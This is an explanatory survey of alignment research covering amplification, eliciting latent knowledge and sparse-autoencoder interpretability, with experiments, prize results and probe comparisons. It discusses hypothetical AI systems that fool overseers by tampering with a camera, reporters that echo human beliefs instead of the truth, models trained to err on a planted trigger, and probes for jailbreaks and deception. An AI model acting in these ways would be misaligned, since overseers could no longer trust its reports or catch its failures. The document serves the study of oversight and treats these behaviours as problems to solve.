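If every round of training worked perfectly, $X$ would approach an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Paul Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in 2016, a man named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would with its help. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult more copies, and so on forever.

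No amount of computing power could run HCH, because its tree of copies never ends. If each copy asks three questions, the twentieth level alone has about 3.5 billion copies. Each copy must also imitate Hugh perfectly. Better models and more computing power can only bring an approximation closer to HCH.

HCH was meant as a definition. Christiano considered it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with unlimited help. With this definition, researchers can ask whether HCH would give good answers separately from whether training produces something close to HCH. If HCH wouldn't give good answers, training a model to match it more closely won't help.

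Christiano was unsure about both. A practical version can't be more capable than the model it is built on, and he didn't know whether it would be as capable. He also thought a more cautious Hugh would be more likely to stay true to human interests but would get less done.

A commenter on the post, cousin_it, pointed out that many machines, some of them weird, could satisfy the definition while giving different answers. For example, if Hugh repeated whatever the machine told him, any answer would fit. Real training is less exposed to this problem because it starts with questions that the person can answer unaided.

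### Film reviews in small pieces

The research organisation Ought tested the task-splitting part of the idea with people, an approach it called factored cognition. It first tried to break whole tasks into pieces, then switched in 2019 to breaking up the evaluation of experts' work.

Ought (2020) based its experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

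Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, about half of them for false claims:

| What the argument contained | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Splitting the evaluation seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. The researchers chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data, separately for each row. With three other choices of cutoffs, accuracy on the longest arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought could not tell whether adding subclaims made a real difference, and judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

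The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, looked plausible because the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that the characters were immature adults, but that information was scattered across the text, so no short quotation could convey it.

Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with deeper arguments, and eventually to check claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The commenter Wei Dai replied that the results did "not seem very conclusive" and that he couldn't find anything more recent.

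### Summaries of summaries

The most realistic test was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated the process until it had a single summary of the book.

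The training followed OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit posts. The people comparing summaries didn't have to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Reading a full book took them over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

Wu and colleagues ran the final test on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary each, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

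Training on the higher levels of the process didn't help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. This reduces the training needed, since the model could apply what it had learned to the rest of the book. But it is a bad sign for amplification, which depends on learning from combined answers. The last large model trained on every level did worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain why and didn't rule out a bug or chance.

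### Can hard judgments be split up?

The case for amplification requires only that splitting a problem among copies of a model helps a little. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies working together do just 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work. Organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, and copies trained only to answer the question shouldn't have those problems. The next model doesn't have to solve the problem in pieces either. It can find its own method, including one that treats the problem as a whole.

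Some parts of hard problems can be solved separately. In a discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, an experiment in which people took turns working on a problem, one commenter recalls a question about prime numbers that needed a fast test for primes. Someone could write that test in about ten minutes without understanding the rest of the question.

Critics accept that many tasks can be split up, as factory work is, but they object that amplification needs nearly all tasks to be divisible, including the subproblems of subproblems. A single part that nobody can divide or answer directly may make the final answer wrong. Critics also doubt that a group can do as well as its best member when everyone sees only a small piece. The group could always match that member by letting them do all the work, but then that person would see the whole task.

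The book summaries fail in two ways that bear on this dispute. One appears in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* where somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model took this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A better version of the method could fix this by letting a person or model ask what was happening in the scene.

The other kind is harder to fix. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost from the summaries even if it is central to the book. A reader who sees only the summaries has no reason to ask about it. This is the strongest argument against splitting, and the same problem arose with the film reviews. Newer models can read a whole novel at once. That might solve the problem for the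 model, but not for a human judge who has no time to read the book.

There is also some doubt that a person working with the model will do better than the model alone, as supporters assume. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini assistant for factual errors. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working without it. People did better with the AI's help, but still not as well as the AI alone.

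Jain and colleagues used human raters to improve on the AI's accuracy. They gave the raters only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and showed them the evidence it had found but not its conclusions. Accuracy across the whole set rose to 91.3%. The benefit of seeing the evidence faded as the raters gained practice. The AI also gave them a ready-made report and didn't answer their questions, so this was not quite amplification. Still, the result suggests that a person can improve on a stronger model, depending on which questions the person gets and what help the model provides.

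### How small errors add up

Even if a task splits cleanly, the parts have to be reliable. Suppose an answer needs 100 parts to be right, each is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

With 200 parts, the chance of getting them all right is only 13%. For a 90% chance of getting all of 100 parts right, each would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

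If three copies answered each part and their mistakes were independent, taking a majority vote would raise the 37% to about 97%. But copies of the same model will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

Many tasks tolerate more errors than this calculation suggests. A mistake about one passage of a novel may never reach the final summary, much as a stable argument in prover-estimator debate can hold despite a few weak subclaims. Yet the summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the model's work on any of the individual tasks. People could not catch earlier mistakes because they didn't check the original text. They also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were confusing, which made training less reliable at the levels where errors had built up.

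In the puzzle experiments, the program could catch some errors before they spread. For instance, when the model named the next point on a route, the program checked that this point was adjacent to the current one. If the answers were inconsistent, the program could return a question mark instead of a guess. A person assessing a transit plan would have few checks that quick and certain.

### Status in late 2026

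In a revised version of their 2025 paper that cites work from 2026, Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification among proposed techniques "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". Summarising novels is a realistic task, but the OpenAI project left out important parts of the method. It used a fixed rule to divide the books, and no model learned to summarise a whole book in one step. In the 2018 puzzles, a program replaced the person. Neither project ran the method as proposed, so iterated amplification remains below level 1, unless one accepts the argument that reasoning models are already amplification in practice.

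In 2018, none of the four readiness signals met the strict definition. The experiments used one size of model, so nobody knew whether the results would improve with scale. The large reduction in consultations came from a single comparison, not a series of measurements showing a decline. Christiano and colleagues expected that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model to imitate the person, but cited no measurements of progress towards one. They listed the simplifications that later work would have to remove, but gave no order for removing them and no test for each.

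Language models improved, but amplification did not soon follow, mainly because an idea was missing. By 2021 Wu and colleagues had a model that could write plausible summaries at every level, but they still described determining which tasks can be split up as an open problem. Debate had a similar problem with long arguments, which Google DeepMind avoided in its 2026 training run by using a game without subclaims. Amplification can't avoid the problem this way, because it gets its training signal from splitting the question.

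## Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and amplification help a judge work out whether an AI system's answer is right. In some cases the system may already know, and if there were a way to train it to answer honestly, the judge could simply ask. Finding such a way is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They described the goal and explained how each method they could think of might fail, but had no solution to offer.

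### A vault and a fooled camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate. The system has a predictor, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

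Some plans make the diamond look safe on video without keeping it safe. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the system would then search for plans that fool all of them.

To predict the misleading video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the camera no longer shows what is in the room. That information should be somewhere in its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

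### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer. It might then stay honest in situations people can't judge, but two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training.

The first is the direct translator, which determines what is happening from the activations and describes it in human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point with the diamond and outputs its location. The second is the human simulator, which uses the predicted video to infer what a person would believe after watching it.

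Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can go into the training data, because people would label the third wrongly. The two reporters therefore get identical scores in training. Mistakes in the data would favour the human simulator over the honest reporter, the direct translator, because the simulator copies people's errors.

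A human simulator is useless for oversight. Its answers are only what people would have concluded from the video anyway, so the AI system still does best by fooling them.

### One counterexample is enough

ARC judged proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which the training could go wrong, including how the predictor works and which bad reporter it might produce. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training wouldn't produce that reporter. If the reply doesn't hold up, the proposal fails.

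The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. In most of the examples, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues expected real models to be much messier, but they would not accept a method that failed in this simple case.

The breaker must still show that the reporter gave a clearly wrong answer to a clear question, and that the model had latent knowledge of the right one. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair example, but a thief replacing it atom by atom over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. The builder must train an honest system using only slightly more computing than the same system would need without the safeguard, or developers would have a reason to leave it out.

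The main argument for such a strict standard is that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, before researchers can find another. The standard also speeds up research, because people can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. However, under this standard, evidence that a method usually works does not count in its favor.

### Labels from people who know more

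One proposal is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, then labels the data. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and a direct translator gets it right.

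The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It catches everything a human operator could do, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails when the AI system exploits a physical effect that no human knows about, which is when people need the reporter.

Researchers could use debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling to train AI assistants that might help people understand more. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and still found a counterexample. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than people and their assistants need. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that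 can also explain why each protein folds as it does. With the same amount of computation, the AI system would still have knowledge that its overseers lack, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed overseers would still pass the training.

If this argument is right, debate and amplification could both succeed and still leave ELK unsolved. But nobody has shown that gradient descent actually outpaces assisted human understanding in this way.

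### Rewarding early answers

Other proposals concern how the reporter reaches its answer. The predictor has to work out what happens in the room before it can work out what the camera will show. A direct translator can answer after the first step, but a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late steps of the predictor's computation, and for doing a lot of computation of its own.

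To defeat this, the breaker imagines a careful thief who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has altered the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but he may or may not steal it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore output "safe" sooner than an honest one can finish, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

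### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered the public prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, conceded that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The prize-winning proposals had survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC published new ones that defeated the main families of these proposals.

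One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually. Suppose that in a series of videos, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft in each video until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly says that the diamond is safe. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers throughout. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

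ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence hardly changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change abruptly.

Another group of winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. If the first reporter is honest, each later one may need only a small update to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hold a similar view about why honesty might last through training. The approach could fail if a predictor develops an entirely new way of representing the world. Translating it could require adding so much to the reporter that simulating a human might be the smaller change.

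The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained ideas new to it. However, most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entries were more similar than it had expected. When many people independently arrive at the same ideas, they have probably already found the obvious ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

Experimenters worked on an easier problem, in which a language model answers questions whose answers they already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read answers from a model's activations without using its output or any human labels. They no longer required a guarantee and instead assumed that few features in a language model are as logically consistent as truth.

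Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate.
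4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into the probability that a statement is true.

The probe learns by minimising this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both is consistent but favours neither answer, and its loss is 0.25.

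Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%.

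The four-point lead over the models' own answers was very uneven across models. CCS gained 12.7 points with T5 and 5.7 with GPT-J, the two models that were worst at answering directly. With the other three, CCS scored about two points higher or lower than the models' own answers.

One test came closer to the vault scenario. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the models would imitate them and give false answers while still representing the truth internally. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is an example of activations holding better information than a model's output, though it comes from one model and a mild kind of falsehood.

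CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of statements is true. Burns and colleagues scored both options and reported the more accurate one, which requires the correct answers. They suggested a way to choose without those answers, but didn't use it for their main results.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argued that CCS doesn't search for knowledge. Varma and two other people had won one of ARC's prizes in 2022.

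They proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe that tracks it gets a perfect score. Suppose half the questions end in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". A probe could treat "Yes" as true for every banana question and "No" as true for every shed question. Its probabilities for the two answers would always be 0 and 1, which add up to 1 and leave no uncertainty, so its loss would be zero.

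The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether it would, the researchers added one of the two words at random to prompts about film reviews and ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Without the added words, CCS and two simpler methods that don't use labels had judged the reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods had sorted the prompts by the added word, and so had many of the 50 CCS probes, some of which identified the word with 100% accuracy.

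In a second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. A third experiment used a different task, and its prompts described Alice's general views but never gave her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions where her views were relevant.

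The Alice experiments are a small version of the human simulator problem, because the probes found what a person would say instead of what was true. The setup was artificial, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically. Still, Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

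They also cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that a standard statistical technique, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. So the logical consistency that was supposed to single out truth may have contributed very little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later accepted part of the criticism. It starts from the point that when CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

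### Models that err on cue

If probes trained without labels find the wrong thing, training them with labels might help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes 12 sets of questions and a group of models that researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models answered normally without "Bob", so the researchers could be fairly sure that a model knew an answer even when it gave a false one.

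Probes usually found the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially when they read the network's middle layers. The best probe was a logistic regression trained on labelled pairs of opposite statements.

This result is encouraging for ARC's initial simple strategy, in which a reporter learns from questions people can answer. But the experiment was easier than the original problem. The researchers had an answer key, and the errors followed a cue they had planted, whereas the vault's AI system would make errors wherever people couldn't see them. That system would also be searching for plans that look good, while nothing in the experiment was searching for ways to get past the probe.

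### What ARC works on now

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the mathematics of explaining what neural networks do. It published a paper on reasoning about quantities as if they were independent when nobody can prove that they are, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. In 2024, ARC still referred readers of its website to the ELK report for its broader research agenda.

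*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, describes the current plan at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing how the model works, without waiting to see it happen. Developers would then train the model to bring the estimate down. So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, and on average it takes less computation than running the network on many random inputs.

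Trained networks are much harder to analyse because training builds structure into them. ARC hopes to record this structure as it appears, partly because a finished network may be too scrambled to analyse. The same obstacle came up in the contest, where one counterexample involved a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that no test could recognise it. Most cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible. An observer who had watched the network develop might not need to unscramble it.

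The part of the plan closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to tell whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. In the vault example, a diamond usually appears on camera because there is one in the room, and the detector would flag a video that showed a diamond for some other reason. But according to the same account, nobody has turned this hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

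Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that researchers still can't tell from a model's activations when it has failed. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In 2021 he had put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. These estimates concern different things, so they don't show how much his view of ELK has changed.

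### Why the readiness signals were weak

In late 2026, ELK is still below level 1 because it has no complete procedure that anyone could run. The probes can be run, but they are inference-time tests of an easier problem.

A forecaster in 2021 had almost nothing to work with, because there were no experiments whose results could improve with scale and no method whose cost could fall. Burns and colleagues later ran some experiments, but their six models differed in design and training as well as size, so the results can't show a trend with scale.

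Growing model capabilities were a misleading signal that ELK would become usable. ELK needs models that know a lot and can answer questions in plain language, and those were clearly on the way. But it also needs a guarantee against every counterexample, which requires an idea that is still missing, and no benchmark measures progress towards it.

Better models might even make the problem harder. A human simulator needs a model of how people think, and people don't become more complicated as AI improves. A direct translator has to interpret the predictor, which may grow larger and stranger. If training favours simple reporters, progress in AI could therefore make a human simulator more likely, and a more capable reporter would also be better at simulating people. However, a direct translator can reuse the predictor's computations about what is happening, which may save more computation as predictors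 grow. Christiano and colleagues left open which effect would be larger.

The Alignment Research Center had a written research method with a clear test for every proposal, but the method gave no way to estimate how many more rounds of proposals and counterexamples would be needed. At the end of 2021, the center was optimistic that within a year it would make significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The similarity of the entries to its contest a few months later was a better guide to what followed, though few forecasters would have thought to look for it.

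The current work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is easier to track, because people can measure improvements in its estimates for random networks and plot them over time. In 2026 ARC helped launch another contest, this time to improve those estimates. A good trend would still be weak evidence about trained networks, since ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of one. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

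### Would usually be enough?

All of this assumes that an oversight method must work even in the worst case. Many people who are optimistic about AI safety doubt that. According to Christiano and colleagues, these optimists think that reporters trained on easy questions may turn out to be honest about hard ones, or that people may need to oversee only weaker AI systems, which can then help solve the rest of the problem. The experiments with "Bob" give some support to the first hope.

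ARC's later work drew a similar objection. In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one critic asked for a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions people make when they analyse a model. ARC called this probably the best critique of its agenda in years and admitted that its reply didn't fully answer the central concern.

How useful it is to have a reporter that is usually right depends on how people use it. Suppose the vault's AI system considers 10,000 plans, 100 of which tamper with the camera, and the reporter catches 99 of those. If the remaining plan produces the best-looking video, the system will choose it. The reporter will then have failed completely despite being 99% reliable, because the search selected the one tampering plan it missed. The same reporter would be very useful to someone auditing a finished model that had never trained or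 searched against it. That doesn't settle whether such average-case results should count as progress on ELK.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He describes ARC's approach as a backup plan in case they do.

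## Reading a model's internals with sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying latent knowledge used probes that each test for one thing, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to list all the concepts a language model is using at a given moment, without anyone naming them in advance. With such a list, an overseer might notice that a model was representing deception while it wrote an innocent-looking answer.

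SAEs are an unusually direct test of whether improvement with scale predicts usefulness. Between 2023 and 2024, researchers scaled SAEs from a tiny model to production models, and the method's own scores improved smoothly with size. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler tool outperformed SAEs on a safety task, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

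### More concepts than neurons

Many of a language model's neurons, the basic units of the network, stand for more than one concept, which makes the model harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean.

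Suppose a network has to record whether features A and B are present but has room for only one number. It can store 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. This works unless both are present, when they cancel out to 0 and the network loses both. If each feature appears independently in 20% of inputs, both appear together in 4%. If each appears in 1%, both appear together in only one input in 10,000, so the network can store a second feature with very few errors.

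*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks learn on their own to store more features than they have numbers to hold them. When features were often present, a network with room for two numbers stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites.

Experimenters choose the features in toy networks, so they can measure superposition exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for instance, uses a network that represents 100 features with 20 units. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found them.

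### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE reads the activations at one point in a language model, one token at a time. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the activations $x$ into a score $f_i$ for each feature in a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than there are activations. Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from the scores:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

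Here $d_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, with length 1, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both layers to make this quantity small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the scores to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly with scores of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1), or with a score of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. The second option has a lower penalty because its scores total 5 rather than 7. If activations often point along (0.6, 0.8), having a feature for that direction lowers the penalty. Researchers hope such directions correspond to concepts the model uses.

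The SAE is trained without labels. After training, people or another model read the texts on which a feature scores highest and work out what the feature seems to mean.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the neurons gave its predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

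Larger dictionaries also made finer distinctions. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did, and one of these puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text. As a check, they ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They could make little sense of the features it found there, apart from those for single tokens, so the structure in the original model did not come from the text alone.

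The results made Anthropic optimistic. In a post about the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

Less than eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use. The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The training loss fell roughly as a power law with computing, so each doubling of computing cut the loss by about the same proportion.

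Many features were easy to recognise. One for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the SAE had been trained only on text. Changing a feature could change what the model did. When the researchers turned up a feature for addition while Sonnet read code that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3.

They also found features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. They warned against concluding much from this, because a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar.

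The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought that finding every feature might take much more compute than training the model took.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. The sparsity penalty makes scores too small, so they dropped it and kept only the $k$ highest scores for each token. With this and other changes, only 7% of the features were dead.

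### A smooth curve with a floor

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of SAEs on GPT-4. When an SAE may use 32 features per token, it simplifies to roughly:

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activations. Going from 1 million to 16 million features lowers the predicted error from about 36% to 30%. If the formula held for any number of features, no dictionary could get the error below 20% without using more features per token. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

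How good these numbers look depends on what they are compared with. When the researchers put the reconstruction from their largest SAE into GPT-4, it kept 98.2% of the predictive benefit of the original activations, by a measure like the one Bricken and colleagues used. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The 98.2% is flattering because it compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, which makes GPT-4's predictions far worse.

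Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly by having a separate entry for every possible set of activations, and still reveal nothing. So they also used measures besides reconstruction, such as how well the best single feature could answer each of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text. These measures generally improved with dictionary size, but none of them compared an SAE with a probe trained for the same task.

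### A simpler tool does better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison. They reasoned that if SAEs would help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with something practical. The practical task they chose was detecting users who asked a model for help with something harmful.

The simpler tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Some probes read the activations directly, while others used only one or a few SAE features. The researchers then tested all the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included harmful requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and harmless prompts that looked harmful,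 such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

SAE probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Probes restricted to one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. Probes with around 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

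Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded useful information. A linear probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction lost about 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on new ones. So a reconstruction can look almost perfect in an ordinary test and still lack information that matters in unfamiliar cases, where an overseer most needs help.

One limit of the experiment is that harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts that even an ideal SAE might not represent with a single feature. Another is that the researchers also used an SAE to correct the training data for the linear probe, the method SAEs were being compared with. They noticed through an SAE feature for question marks that only their harmless training examples contained questions, and they fixed this before training the final probes. Without that fix, the linear probe might have learned to treat questions as safe.

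Templeton and colleagues had earlier found, by contrast, that SAE features were usually easier to interpret and better for steering a model than simple directions. But they built those directions from only the few examples they used to find the features, while the DeepMind probe was trained on thousands, so the two results are compatible. An SAE may be worth having when labelled examples are scarce, but a trained probe is likely to be better when there are plenty.

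### Strong baselines and a change of priorities

Results on one task would not have justified changing a research programme, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and in difficult conditions, and found no consistent advantage over other methods. SAEs at first looked useful for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives achieved similar results.

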